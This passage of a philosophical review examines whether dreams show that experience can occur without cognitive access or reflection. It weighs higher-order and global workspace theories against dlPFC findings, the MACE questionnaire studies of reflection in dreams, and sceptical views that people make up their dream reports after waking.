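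Sebastián has three answers to the suggestion that dream experience is sparse. Dreams may only seem sparse because we forget them quickly. He grants that we may fill in details when we remember a dream, and considers this a serious possibility, but the same could be true of any experience we describe afterwards. His main answer is that higher-order theorists already describe waking experience as sparse. In response to Sperling's letter experiment, they said that people experience an array of letters without experiencing each particular letter. Richard Brown and Hakwan Lau have suggested that we may not experience any definite colour at the edge of the visual field. If waking experience is already that sparse, dreams would have to be much sparser to match the low activity in the dlPFC, which Sebastián finds implausible.

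This last answer is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows how much dlPFC activity a higher-order thought requires, so nobody can say how sparse dreams would have to be to explain the drop in activity. The dlPFC also has other functions when people are awake. Sebastián himself links it to expectation, working memory and deliberate control, and dreamers seem to lose much of the last two. The drop could reflect those losses, with higher-order thoughts largely unchanged. So the sparse-dream reply may not need very sparse dreams, but it does need better evidence of how detailed dreams are than people's memories of them.

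Weisberg finally replies that higher-order theorists don't have to accept the anatomy, or the link with report, that makes them vulnerable. Brown lists the other places he suggests for higher-order thoughts: the medial prefrontal cortex, where Peter Carruthers's mindreading system may be; the anterior cingulate cortex, which fits Antonio Damasio's account of self-consciousness; and assemblies of neurons spread across the brain and connected by a particular kind of synapse, an idea of Hans Flohr's. Sebastián agrees that his argument doesn't affect theories of this kind, and says he aimed only to show that experience does not require the cognitive access that underlies report.

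Rosenthal can't avoid Sebastián's argument so easily, because he has said that people can report their conscious states and only those. But his recent work ties consciousness to reporting less closely than Sebastián's first premise suggests. In 2025 he argues that a report is good *evidence* of a conscious state because it expresses the person's awareness of being in it, and that the state would be just as conscious if she never expressed that awareness. He makes the point against theories that identify consciousness with its effects, but it also helps him answer the argument from dreams. The woman could have the thought "I am seeing a tiger" while something else she needed to report it, such as the ability to hold a question in mind, was not working. Sebastián could still ask why the thought should survive when so many related processes fail.

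### Ivanowich and the search for another location

The other reply reinterprets the masking experiment, in which volunteers identified a briefly shown square or diamond equally well at two delays but more often said they had seen it at the longer one. Ivanowich (2014), in *The DLPFC is not a NCHOT* (neural correlate of higher-order thoughts), argues that the dlPFC may have a different function from the one Sebastián gives it. The volunteers may first have judged which figure they had been shown, with more or less confidence, and then had a higher-order thought about that judgement. On this reading, the extra dlPFC activity reflects the confidence judgement, and the higher-order thoughts that make experiences conscious occur somewhere else. Low dlPFC activity in REM sleep would then be little evidence about whether dreamers have such thoughts.

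Sebastián objects that people don't need an extra judgement to say whether they saw something. If a friend asks whether you saw the plane that just flew over, you answer from the experience itself. That seems right about planes, but it is less convincing about a figure that flashes up for a fraction of a second before a mask appears around it. In Jannati and Di Lollo's third experiment, the wording of the question changed how often people said "seen", so their answers depended at least partly on a judgement about what to count as seeing.

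Sebastián also argues from the equal accuracy at the two delays. Ivanowich had drawn on a 2004 study by Hauke Heekeren and colleagues, who proposed that the dlPFC decides what a person is seeing by comparing the strength of sensory signals, and linked its activity to the difficulty of the decision. Equal accuracy suggests that the signals were equally strong and the decision equally hard, so difficulty can't explain why the dlPFC was more active at one delay. This is a good objection to using Heekeren's theory to explain the masking result, but it doesn't rule out a difference in confidence, because people can be equally accurate and still differ in how sure they are. When Sebastián first describes the experiment, he says that the "seen" question measures how confident the volunteers were of having seen the figure.

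Sebastián's strongest objection is that no area except the dlPFC differed between the two delays. Ivanowich seems to concede that the volunteers' experiences differed. If so, their higher-order thoughts should have differed too, and so should activity in the area responsible for them. Ivanowich and Weisberg suggest that the scanner may have missed this difference, because the volunteers were also experiencing the screen, the hum of the air conditioning and their own bodies, and one more square would hardly change the total. Sebastián replies that the volunteers were looking straight at the place where the square appeared and attending to it, so the square should have been the most prominent thing in their experience. He is right that an undetected difference is speculative. But Ivanowich could withdraw the concession and say that only the volunteers' confidence differed, in which case the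 experiment would give no information about where higher-order thoughts occur.

A higher-order theorist could instead accept that higher-order thoughts occur in the dlPFC during the day and suggest that another area takes over in sleep. Sebastián grants that the anterior cingulate cortex is a plausible candidate, because it is strongly active in REM sleep and communicates with the relevant sensory and emotional areas. But he sees no reason for the brain to have a second system that works only when the first one doesn't. Most theories of dreaming give dream experience no biological function, or connect it with memory processes that don't need higher-order thoughts. Antti Revonsuo's theory is an exception, because it holds that dreaming lets people rehearse responses to threats. But people can also rehearse these responses while awake, so the same brain structures could be used at night.

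The argument from function is weaker against Rosenthal than it first appears. He doubts that being conscious makes a mental state much more useful even in waking life, and he explains higher-order thoughts as a result of learning how the senses go together, so he would not expect them to have a special function in dreams. Still, there is no evidence that a different brain region takes over at night, and Sebastián is right to find the idea contrived. It would be simpler to say, as Ivanowich does, that researchers have misidentified where higher-order thoughts occur in the waking brain.

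### Dreams as misjudged noise

Hakwan Lau, who ran the masking experiment with Richard Passingham, thinks that to see something consciously is, roughly, for the brain to judge that a sensory signal is real and not noise. On this view, noise passes the threshold for a real signal in a dream.

A made-up example shows why the brain might mistake noise for something real more often in REM sleep. Suppose activity in a visual area averages 0 when nothing is present, with a standard deviation of 1, and the brain accepts anything above 2 as real. If the activity follows a bell curve, noise will pass about 2% of the time. If REM sleep raises the average to 1 and the threshold stays at 2, noise will pass about 16% of the time, and the threshold would have to rise to 3 to bring the rate back down. The probability of a false alarm is 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ), where c is the threshold, μ and σ are the average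 and standard deviation of the noise, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Lau proposes that the sleeping brain fails to raise c because the dlPFC is underactive.

Lau, in *A higher order Bayesian decision theory of consciousness* (2008), uses failures of this kind to explain both hallucinations, in which the brain mistakes noise for a signal, and blindsight, in which it mistakes a usable but weakened signal for noise. On this account the woman's dream is a hallucination. It doesn't matter that she never reflects, because her brain makes the judgement automatically, without her being aware of it.

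Sebastián objected that people in the masking experiment reported seeing more when the dlPFC was more active. Lau could say that dlPFC activity reflects the work of adjusting the threshold rather than how often signals pass it. But then he would need a new explanation for the masking result, which he and Passingham took as a sign of conscious seeing. The account is also incomplete, because it may explain why the woman sees something but not why the noise takes the form of a tiger in her grandmother's kitchen.

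Lau defends a later version, called perceptual reality monitoring, in his 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*. As Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* summarises it, a percept becomes conscious when a higher-order process tags it as reflecting the real world. Psychologists have long used "reality monitoring" for telling real from imagined events in *memory*, so the name can mislead. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* calls the perceptual ability "reality testing" and illustrates it with an experiment by Cheves Perky. She showed people dim pictures of objects they were trying to imagine, and they mistook the pictures for their own mental images. A dreamer makes the opposite mistake and takes something her brain has produced for something in the world.

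People who are awake can also mistake imagination for perception, as dreamers do. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, built on experiments in which people trying to detect a faint stimulus sometimes mistook an imagined one for a perceived one. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, summarise a 2025 finding by Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues that the brain tells the two apart using signals in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, and that higher regions monitor these signals. Lau's theory predicts this sort of arrangement, though the people in these experiments were awake.

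Lucid dreams are often as vivid as ordinary ones, which looks like a problem for this theory. If the woman sees the tiger only because her brain has tagged it as real, one might expect it to disappear when she realises that it isn't. The theorist answers by separating two kinds of monitoring, and Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming use lucid dreaming as their example. At the perceptual level, the scene feels real in both kinds of dream. At the cognitive level, an ordinary dreamer also takes it to be real, while a lucid dreamer knows that it isn't. Visual illusions work in the same way, since two lines of equal length can still look unequal after you have measured them.

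The theory therefore predicts that when a dreamer becomes lucid, her visual system will go on treating the scene as something perceived. Some evidence supports this. LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo found that lucid dreamers' eyes follow a moving dream object smoothly, as they would follow a real one, whereas the eyes of people who imagine a moving object do not. The division into two levels would look much less plausible if the tiger faded into something like a daydream whenever the woman became lucid. The theory would be wrong if the tiger stayed just as vivid even though her brain had stopped tagging it as real.

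However, lucid dreams still pose a difficulty for Lau's original explanation of why we dream. Dresler and colleagues describe brain scans in which the dlPFC was more active in lucid dreams than in ordinary REM sleep. If we dream because an underactive dlPFC lets noise through, the dream should weaken when the dlPFC becomes more active, and Sebastián says he isn't sure how to reconcile the scans with Lau's explanation. Lau could answer that the renewed activity supports the knowledge that one is dreaming, and that the perceptual tagging happens elsewhere. But he would then be giving up the claim that dreams occur because the dlPFC is underactive, and its low activity in REM sleep would no longer support his account.

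### Broadcast inside a sleeping brain

Other access theories explain consciousness without higher-order thoughts. According to the global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed from a proposal by Bernard Baars, information becomes conscious when it enters a widespread network of brain areas that makes it available to many specialised systems at once. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes this network as mainly higher association areas of the cortex, especially but not only the prefrontal cortex.

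The theory allows a simple account of the tiger dream. Information about the tiger reaches the systems that produce fear, choose a route and put words together, so the woman is afraid, heads for the stairs and shouts to her sister. It also reaches memory, since she can describe the tiger at breakfast. On this account, the information is widely accessible inside her brain, and only the last step, moving her real body, is missing. Michael Tye could say much the same about his requirement that the content of an experience be available for forming beliefs and guiding action.

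This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the sleeper's stillness that she has no access to her dream, but it only partly answers Sebastián, who never relied on her stillness. He would ask how the broadcast works if the dlPFC, which he thinks is necessary for access, is underactive. The workspace theorist has to answer that the rest of the network is enough. In 2018, Peter Fazekas and Georgina Nemeth defended the related idea that some kinds of cognitive access may not depend on the dlPFC.

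*On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) explains that workspace theorists built their theory from experiments comparing what happens when an awake person does or doesn't become aware of a particular thing, and that they at first treated the person's overall state as background. The theory therefore sets no threshold for how much of the network has to be working in someone who is asleep. *On the utility of toy models* gives the extreme example of two neurons connected to a tiny recurrent network, which can meet the theory's functional criteria. Unless workspace theorists specify how much broadcasting is enough, they will be able to find enough of it in almost any dreaming brain.

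Daniel Dennett connects consciousness with access even more closely. He holds that there are no facts about what a person is experiencing apart from the effects on what she later does and remembers. He and Michael Cohen describe these effects as products of cognitive access, and their main examples are verbal reports and button presses. Sleepers don't press buttons, but memory also counts as an effect, so a dream that someone describes at breakfast may qualify as conscious.

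If Dennett's view applies to dreams, there may be no fact about whether a dreamer saw stripes in her sleep or her memory added them as she woke. His own example is someone who sees a long-haired woman without glasses but, because a memory of another woman intrudes, ends up with an experience of a short-haired woman with glasses. He thinks there is no fact about whether the person experienced the long hair and then forgot it, or never experienced it. That is easier to accept about a fraction of a second than about a dream that lasted twenty minutes. Rosenthal rejects Dennett's general view because he thinks that most conscious states have no effect on behaviour and that many are too brief to leave a memory. If he is right, people could have many dreams that are experiences by his standard but not by Dennett's.

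### Which versions remain exposed

How much of a problem dreams pose for any of these theories depends on how specific the theory is about the brain. Domhoff (2023) applies a model on which brain areas at an intermediate level support dreaming, while self-reflective consciousness also needs the dlPFC and other frontal areas to re-represent the contents of those areas. Higher-order theorists who require this frontal step only for self-reflection can accept everything Sebastián reports about REM sleep, but those who require it for any experience at all can do so only if the remaining frontal activity is enough.

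| Version of the theory | What in a dream would count against it |
|---|---|
| Experience requires explicit reflection | Any ordinary dream that is an experience and in which the dreamer does not reflect |
| Experience requires detailed higher-order thoughts in the dlPFC | A richly detailed dream with too little dlPFC activity to support such thoughts |
| Experience requires higher-order thoughts, location unspecified | Nothing yet, because nobody knows where to look |
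| Experience requires a perceptual tag of "real" | A vivid dream scene that the monitoring system has classified as noise or imagination |
| Experience requires broadcast through the dlPFC | Any dream experience while the dlPFC cannot take part in the broadcast |
| Experience requires broadcast through some wide network | An experience confined to sensory areas, with no influence on the dreamer's other thoughts or actions |
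| Experience consists in its effects on action and memory | Nothing, because a dream without effects would not count as an experience |

Rosenthal's position is closest to the second row only because he is tentatively interested in the dlPFC. Without that interest, he would move to the third row, where Sebastián's argument no longer applies. He would then need to say where in the brain higher-order thoughts occur, and until he did, a recording of a dreaming brain could not support his theory either.

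## The view that ordinary dreamers do reflect and choose

Tracey Kahan and Stephen LaBerge question the claim that ordinary dreamers don't reflect. Defenders of higher-order and access theories mostly accept this claim and argue about what follows from it. Kahan and LaBerge think that people in ordinary dreams often weigh things up, concentrate, make choices and consider their own thoughts, much as they do when awake, but usually don't realize that they are dreaming. Their view is a version of what dream researchers call the continuity hypothesis.

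In *Lucid dreaming and ventromedial versus dorsolateral prefrontal task performance*, Neider, Pace-Schott and colleagues (2010) state the opposing view that a key difference between waking and dreaming is meta-awareness, which they define as insight into one's mental state. Their example is that awake people know they are awake and can tell waking from dreaming. But the definition is much broader than the example, since a dreamer can notice her own fear without realising that she is dreaming.

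Kahan and LaBerge (1994), in *Lucid dreaming as metacognition*, treated lucidity as one of several examples of reflective awareness in dreams, meaning awareness of one's ongoing thoughts, feelings or actions. LaBerge (2000), in *Lucid dreaming*, rightly added that lucid dreams prove that dreaming doesn't require the loss of self-reflection, even if that loss is typical. This doesn't establish how often people reflect in dreams that are not lucid. To find out, Kahan and LaBerge asked people the same questions about their dreams and their waking lives.

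### The MACE questionnaire

Their instrument is the Metacognitive, Affective, Cognitive Experience questionnaire, or MACE. Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring one's own thinking and controlling it. Kahan and Sullivan (2012), in *Assessing metacognitive skills in waking and sleep*, give the example of someone reading the instructions for her new camera. She monitors her thinking when she notices that she understands the instructions poorly, and she controls it when she decides to reread them.

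The current version of the MACE has ten yes-or-no questions:

- Four are about noticing. Did something suddenly capture your attention? Did you feel any emotions? Did you comment to yourself about a person or event? Were you concerned about the impression you made?
- Three are about reflection. Did you think about your own thoughts or feelings, about what you were doing, or about what was happening around you?
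- Three are about self-regulation. Did you choose between options, focus on a task for a while, or have unusual difficulty with something you were trying to do?

*Cognition and metacognition in dreaming and waking* (Kahan and LaBerge, 1996) was the first of the main comparisons. Forty-three undergraduates each described one well-remembered dream and one waking experience, then answered an early version of the MACE about both, giving an example for every "yes". Trained judges answered the same questions using only the written descriptions. The students reported more of this kind of thinking than the judges found, but the two sets of ratings agreed on how dreaming compared with waking. Neither showed a difference in self-reflection, internal commentary, sudden or focused attention, concern about appearances, emotion or thwarted intentions. Both students and judges found choice more often in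 the waking experiences.

Kahan, LaBerge and colleagues (1997), in *Similarities and differences between dreaming and waking cognition*, tested 38 people with practice in recalling dreams or observing themselves, and 50 novices. The two groups gave broadly the same results, and none of the features measured was rare in dreams or waking life. Attention, internal commentary and concern about appearances were similar in both, but choice, emotion and self-reflection about events differed. *Consciousness across Sleep and Wake* describes the dreams as more emotional and lower in feelings of volition. According to Neider and colleagues, a direct comparison that LaBerge reported in 2000 showed similar levels of self-reflection in both states but only about half as much voluntary choice in dreams.

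Kahan and LaBerge (2011), in *Dreaming and waking*, used several samples from late-night REM sleep and from waking life instead of a single well-remembered dream. The cognitive and sensory qualities of dreaming and waking experience were again surprisingly similar. The large differences were in orientation to reality and logical organisation, for instance in how bizarre or typical the events, actions and places were. The dreamers seem to have thought in familiar ways about much stranger situations. This also suggests that ordinary dreamers, besides not knowing that they are dreaming, accept places and events that would make them suspicious when awake.

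Kahan and Sullivan tested the MACE questionnaire with 184 students, who each reported two dreams and two waking experiences. For the dreams, the students set an alarm half an hour earlier than usual, wrote down roughly the last fifteen minutes of the dream and then answered the questionnaire. For the waking experiences, they did the same when an alarm went off during the day. In one group of 93, the students answered again after about ten minutes, and their two total scores correlated at .90 on average. So people answer the questions consistently, but their answers could still be inaccurate.

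### What the similar scores mean

A finding of "no difference" in 43 people is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose 12 of them answered the self-reflection question differently for their dream and their waking experience, with 9 reporting reflection only when awake and 3 only in the dream. That would be a gap of 14 percentage points, but it would not be statistically significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.15). The repeated results for attention and commentary are more convincing than any single one, but the 1996 and 1997 results for self-reflection disagree.

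The questions also cover much more than meta-awareness. The woman who dreamed of the tiger could answer "yes" to seven of the MACE's ten questions without ever having thought about her own mind. The tiger captured her attention, she felt fear, she thought about what was happening around her, she chose the stairs over the garden door, and she focused on getting away. If she also thought "that animal has no business in here", she commented to herself about an event, and if her legs felt heavy on the stairs, she had unusual difficulty.

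Only the question about one's own thoughts or feelings is clearly about meta-awareness. When Kahan and Sullivan analysed which answers tended to go together, the three questions on reflection fell into three different groups. Thinking about one's thoughts or feelings was grouped with emotion and concern about appearances. Thinking about what one was doing was grouped with choice and concentration, and thinking about one's surroundings with sudden attention and internal commentary. The analysis combined dreaming and waking answers, so it doesn't show how thought is organised in dreams, but it suggests that "reflective awareness" in this research covers several different things. The earlier version had only one question on reflection, about one's own thoughts, feelings, attitudes, motivations or behaviour. It was closer to meta-awareness, though people could also answer "yes" if they had thought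 only about their behaviour.

The questions also cover a whole episode, so a "yes" means only that the person did something at least once in about fifteen minutes. If the woman noticed her own panic once, halfway up the stairs, she would answer "yes" to the question about her feelings, even if she saw and feared the tiger without reflecting for the rest of the dream. Those unreflective moments would be enough to support the view that experience can occur without meta-awareness.

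### Single-mindedness and the evidence for a deficit

The American sleep researcher Allan Rechtschaffen gave the classic statement of the deficit view in 1978, when he called dreams single-minded. People who are awake often have a second line of thought that comments on the first. For instance, they may notice that they are bored while listening to a lecture. Rechtschaffen thought dreamers have only the first line of thought and are absorbed in it.

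Moffitt, Purcell and colleagues (1991), in *Single-Mindedness and Self-Reflectiveness*, objected that Rechtschaffen's evidence was personal and impressionistic, and ran laboratory tests of his claim that dreams are single-minded. They woke 16 men in one study, and 12 men and 12 women in another, from REM sleep and two stages of non-REM sleep, and rated the dream reports on a nine-step scale of self-reflectiveness. Between 80 and 90% of reports were single-minded (level 6 or below), and 10 to 15% were higher. Reports from REM sleep were more self-reflective than those from non-REM sleep, and people who often remembered their dreams gave more self-reflective reports than people who seldom did. Moffitt and colleagues concluded that Rechtschaffen was right about most dreams but wrong to generalize to all of them.

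These figures are less of a problem for Kahan and LaBerge than they seem, because the scale measures something other than ordinary reflection and choice. At level 7 the dreamer takes part in the dream and observes it at the same time, at level 8 she has significant control over the story, and at level 9 she reflects on the fact that she is dreaming. A dreamer who turned the tiger into a cat and attributed it to a spell could therefore score 8 without reflecting, while one who thought "I'm panicking" might score no higher than 6. The ratings also depended on what people included in their reports. The 1996 comparison showed that people report more reflection when asked about it directly, either because they leave such thoughts out of written accounts or because the questions prompt them to add some.

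The finding about recall also matters for the MACE, because Kahan and Sullivan accepted only students who remembered dreams on at least two mornings a week. If people who often remember their dreams also reflect more in them, the results will overstate how reflective ordinary dreams are. The 1997 comparison is somewhat reassuring, since the novices gave much the same answers as the practised group.

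The two sides are closest on choice. Dresler and colleagues describe the ordinary dreamer as "a rather passive subject", and their questionnaire partly supports this. *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness* reports that people felt less free to act in ordinary dreams than when awake, and planned less well, but carried out their intentions just as promptly and with as much determination. This fits LaBerge's finding that people do make choices in ordinary dreams, though about half as much as when awake.

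### A scale anchored to waking life

In the MACE, people answer questions about dreams and waking experiences separately. In *Bridging dream and wake states*, Başer, Uzer and colleagues (2026) had people compare the two in each answer. On their questionnaire, the Consciousness States Comparison Scale, people rate features of their most recent dream from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), where 3 means the same as in waking life and 0 means that the feature was absent or they could not report it. The researchers tested 63 questions on 432 people in Türkiye and kept 35, which fell into eight groups. They then confirmed the grouping with another 211 people.

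To test whether the questionnaire works, Başer and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 27% of the first sample with the lowest-scoring 27%. They did not compare dreams in general with waking life, but their numbers allow a rough comparison. The last column shows what the averages would be if the people in between scored about halfway between the two extremes.

| Dimension | Lowest 27% | Highest 27% | Halfway point (waking = 3) |
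|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional awareness | 1.74 | 4.42 | 3.1 |
| Perceptual and bodily senses | 1.62 | 3.87 | 2.7 |
| Cognitive fluency | 1.48 | 3.82 | 2.7 |
| Metacognitive awareness | 1.29 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Spatial awareness | 0.96 | 4.05 | 2.5 |
| Memory | 0.79 | 3.72 | 2.3 |
| Temporal awareness | 0.63 | 3.20 | 1.9 |
| Taste, smell and inner bodily sensations | 0.06 | 2.82 | 1.4 |

On this estimate, emotion is about as strong in dreams as in waking life and everything else is weaker. A small laboratory trial had similar results. Başer and colleagues woke four people from REM sleep 13 times in all, and average scores ranged from 1.64 for taste, smell and inner sensations to 2.97 for emotion. Both sets of figures exaggerate the drop somewhat, because zeros were counted as very low scores even when the person couldn't remember.

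The most important comparison is between metacognitive awareness, which covers awareness and regulation of one's own thinking, and cognitive fluency, which covers thinking itself, such as paying attention and speaking fluently. If dreamers could still think but had lost the ability to reflect on their thinking, metacognitive awareness should be far lower than cognitive fluency. By the rough estimate, it is only slightly lower. The two are also correlated, at .58 in the first sample and .80 in the second. The highest-scoring people rated their metacognitive awareness in dreams above its waking level. Metacognitive awareness also had little to do with lucidity, since it correlated at only .19 with an existing scale called Lucid Mindfulness.

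This evidence slightly favours Kahan and LaBerge's view over the view that reflection disappears in ordinary dreams. About 87% of the respondents were women, and most were students. They filled in the questionnaire at home, so nobody knows whether their dreams came from REM sleep, except for the 13 laboratory awakenings. A dreamer who fails to reflect may also not notice this, and so rate her dream as normal in this respect. When Başer and colleagues first asked 12 people how dreams differ from waking life, 11 mentioned disrupted logic and 8 mentioned changes in the sense of time, but loss of reflection was not among the themes.

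### Whether "how do I escape?" is reflection

Much of the disagreement comes down to which thoughts count. The sentences below might all come from a longer report of the tiger dream.

| Sentence in the report | What the thought is about | Meta-awareness? |
|---|---|---|
| "The tiger was by the garden door." | The scene | No |
| "I thought, how do I escape?" | What to do | No |
| "I took the stairs because it was blocking the door." | A choice and the reason for it | No |
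| "It struck me as odd that a tiger was indoors." | How likely the event is | No |
| "I was terrified." | Her fear, as she describes it once awake | Unclear: she may have felt the fear without thinking about it |
| "I realised I was panicking and told myself to slow down." | Her own state of mind | Yes |
| "I wondered if I was dreaming and decided I wasn't." | Her own state of mind | Yes, but she is not lucid |
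| "I knew it was a dream." | Her own state of mind | Yes, and she is lucid |

When the woman thinks "How do I escape?", she is thinking about the tiger and the house, not her own mind, so this is not meta-awareness. If she went on to think "I can't come up with anything", that would be meta-awareness. Noticing that something is odd often leads to lucidity, but it isn't meta-awareness either, because it is a judgement about the tiger.

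Real reports are harder to classify. *Dreaming, waking conscious experience, and the resting brain* (Wamsley, 2013) quotes a person woken from light non-REM sleep who began "I was thinking about…", then stopped and started again with "I was in a room". The first phrase sounds like awareness of thinking. But the speaker was awake by then and may only have been looking for a way to describe what had been happening.

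By this test, much of what the MACE counts as higher-order thinking is evidence that ordinary dreamers have cognitive access, but it doesn't show that they have meta-awareness. A dreamer who asks how to escape, compares two exits and picks one for a reason is using what she sees to reason and to guide her actions in the dream. If ordinary dreamers do this nearly as often as people who are awake, it is hard to maintain that they have experience without any access. Sebastián means only the access that underlies report, but his case against Michael Tye assumes that the same access serves belief and behaviour. Kahan and LaBerge's findings are therefore a bigger problem for Sebastián than for someone who claims only that dreamers have experiences without reflecting on them.

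### Waking minds that wander

People often fail to notice their own state of mind when they are awake, too. Wamsley cites an estimate that people spend about half of their waking hours thinking about something other than their surroundings. Suppose the woman is at her desk reading a contract while her thoughts drift to a quarrel with her sister. Her eyes move over three pages before she realises she hasn't taken anything in. Until then she was picturing her sister's face and feeling angry, but she hadn't noticed that her mind had wandered.

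*Why are dreams interesting for philosophers?* compares noticing that one's mind has wandered with becoming lucid in a dream. In both cases the person regains control of her thinking. Fox and Girn regard dreaming as an intensified form of mind wandering, with more vivid scenes, stronger emotions and longer stories. However, Wamsley cites evidence that dreams change topic abruptly less often than waking fantasies do.

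If people have experiences without meta-awareness many times a day while awake, we don't need dreams to show that such experiences are possible. Daydreams are in one way better evidence, because an experimenter can question a daydreamer immediately, without waking her first. Rosenthal can still attribute unconscious higher-order thoughts to the daydreamer, as he does to the dreamer.

Dreams may also score close to waking life in Kahan and LaBerge's results partly because people reflect less when awake than researchers tend to assume. Kahan would probably welcome this, since Kahan, Worsley and Blagrove (1995) describe the aim of her work as showing that many apparent deficiencies of ordinary dreams also occur in waking experience. In *Relocating dreams on the conceptual map* (Windt, Bucci and Millière, 2017), Jennifer Windt similarly argues that waking consciousness varies a great deal and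 is too poorly understood to serve as a fixed baseline. But if dreams resemble waking life because people seldom reflect in either, then experience without reflection is common in both, and the continuity hypothesis extends the dissociation to waking life rather than refuting it.

The daydreamer, however, still has the ability to reflect, even though she isn't using it. She doesn't believe that her sister is in the room, and she can say what she is thinking about if a colleague asks. The dreamer may have lost part of this ability, since she can stand in a dead woman's kitchen without realizing that she is dreaming, or even ask herself whether she is dreaming and get the answer wrong. Dreams are therefore still more informative than daydreams about whether experience requires the *capacity* to reflect. *Dreaming as mind wandering* argues that the two are similar, but it still describes dreamers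 as having a "seemingly total lack of metacognitive awareness", where "total" is too strong given the MACE results.

### Rosen's pluralism

Melanie Rosen thinks no single description fits all dreams. In *How bizarre?*, Rosen (2018) argues that their content ranges from mundane scenes indistinguishable from waking life to scenes almost too incoherent to describe. In *Philosophy of the dreaming mind*, Rosen (2022) extends this view to how people think in dreams, including their metacognition. Moffitt's and Başer's data both support her, since some people report almost no reflection in a dream and others report as much as in waking life.

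Pluralism about access implies that dreams differ in how far people can use what they experience. In one dream the woman compares exits, remembers that the bedroom door has a lock and calls to her sister. In another she sees only stripes and feels dread, and neither leads to any thought or action. The first dream is a poor example of experience without access. The second is a much better one, but people find dreams of that kind the hardest to remember and describe.

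This is a problem for Sebastián's use of brain scans. His premise that the dlPFC is deactivated in REM sleep describes the stage as a whole, but if access varies from dream to dream, dlPFC activity may vary with it. The woman's dlPFC might be more active while she is working out how to escape than while she is staring at the stripes. Researchers would need a report and a brain recording from the same dream to show that she had an experience while the mechanism of access was not working.

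## Whether reports after waking show what dreams were like

The argument from dreams depends on the claims that ordinary dreamers have experiences while asleep and that they don't reflect on them. The main evidence for both claims is what people say after they wake up. Some philosophers doubt that these reports show any experience during sleep. Others accept that dreamers have experiences but doubt that people describe them accurately. This milder doubt is harder to answer and matters more for the claim about reflection.

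### Three ways to deny dream experience

Norman Malcolm argued in the 1950s that it makes no sense to say that someone who is sound asleep is having experiences. Like Wittgenstein, he thought the meaning of a word depends on the criteria people use to apply it. We can often tell someone is in pain from how she behaves at the time, but our only criterion for her having dreamed is that she wakes up and tells a dream. If she talks or lashes out before then, Malcolm would say she is partly awake. He accepted that people dream, but he thought someone who was afraid in a dream need not have felt fear in her sleep, just as someone who climbed a mountain in a dream didn't climb one in her sleep.

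*Reporting dream experience* (Windt, 2013) recounts how Malcolm's critics answered him. Chihara and Fodor replied that we can be justified in believing something without a strict criterion for it if the belief is part of a simple, plausible explanation that makes good predictions. Thomas Nagel said that Malcolm had at most made "an observation about our use of the word 'experience'", which doesn't tell us whether anything goes on in a dreamer's mind. These replies are convincing, but Malcolm was right that nobody can check a dream report by comparing it with the dream.

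In 1976, Daniel Dennett used this difficulty to construct a rival theory. In it, the brain composes a story during sleep without the sleeper experiencing any of it, then loads the story into memory as she wakes, like a cassette into a player. The woman would then wake with a vivid memory of a tiger that she never saw, even in a dream. She couldn't tell this memory from a real one, so her report would be no evidence against the theory. Dennett used the cassette theory, without insisting that it was true, to show that dream reports can't settle whether dreams are experiences, and that only a good theory of the brain could.

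Dennett's best evidence comes from dreams that seem to anticipate the event that wakes the sleeper. The French scholar Alfred Maury had a long dream about the Revolution that ended with his execution by guillotine, and woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck. If he experienced the dream in order, it seems to have led up to a blow that hadn't happened yet. Dennett suggested that the brain might keep a library of unused dreams with various endings and choose one to fit the noise or the blow. Rosen gives a less extravagant explanation in *What I make up when I wake up*, suggesting that people rearrange such dreams as they wake and add a build-up that wasn't there. Maury may have been dreaming about something else when he felt the blow, and put the story in order afterwards.

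Stoneham, in *Dreaming, Phenomenal Character, and Acquaintance*, proposes that people have "dreams without dreaming". On this view, a sleeper has ordinary bodily sensations, such as indigestion or cold, and hears some of the noises around her, but doesn't recognise them for what they are because she is asleep. She wakes up confused and uneasy. Since she learned as a child that dreams explain such feelings, she makes up a dream and sincerely believes she had it. Its details come from her own worries and her culture's ideas about dreams. A woman who reports dreaming of a tiger, for example, may only have had a stomach ache while she slept and made up the tiger after she woke.

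Stoneham argues that no theory-neutral evidence counts against the view that people invent their dreams rather than remember them. Dream reports can't settle the dispute, because the dispute is about whether people are remembering or inventing what they report. Brain scans don't help either, because researchers relied on dream reports to learn which patterns go with dreaming. Stoneham thinks the two theories explain the reports about equally well, so we can choose the one that fits our best theories of other things. He is sympathetic to a theory of perception on which seeing a tiger puts us in direct contact with the tiger. Dreams are a problem for this theory because they seem to include similar experiences without any tiger, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to deny that dreamers have such experiences.

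That reason will persuade only people who already like the theory of perception. Stoneham also allows some experience during sleep, since on his account there is something it is like for the sleeper to have her stomach ache. If she feels it without recognising it, she may be having an experience without reflecting on it. But this doesn't help Sebastián, because his argument requires dreamers to have *visual* experiences.

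### Evidence from sleeping bodies

The sceptics' case would be weaker if what people do in their sleep matched the dreams they report afterwards. Researchers have looked for such matches in eye movements, in people who act out their dreams and in tasks that lucid dreamers perform.

Besides the sleeper whose eyes moved up and down during a dream about ladders, the early evidence includes a 1962 study by Howard Roffwarg and colleagues, which found that some eye movements matched the direction in which the dreamer reported looking. But Rosen points out that the early experiments were small, that later ones didn't replicate their results, and that researchers still disagree about whether the eyes follow the dream scene. If the matches are real, at least part of the story existed before the person woke. That would count against Stoneham, but Dennett could say that an unconscious process of composition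 was moving the eyes.

People with REM sleep behaviour disorder provide better evidence about ordinary dreams, because they presumably take the attackers they fight to be real. Rosen describes a man who threw punches in his sleep and said on waking that he had been fighting a squirrel in the attic. The punches fit his report of a fight, but nobody watching could have guessed that the opponent was a squirrel. He might also have been describing a dream from earlier in the night. Patients with this disorder have more violent dreams than other people, so their dreams may be unusual in other ways.

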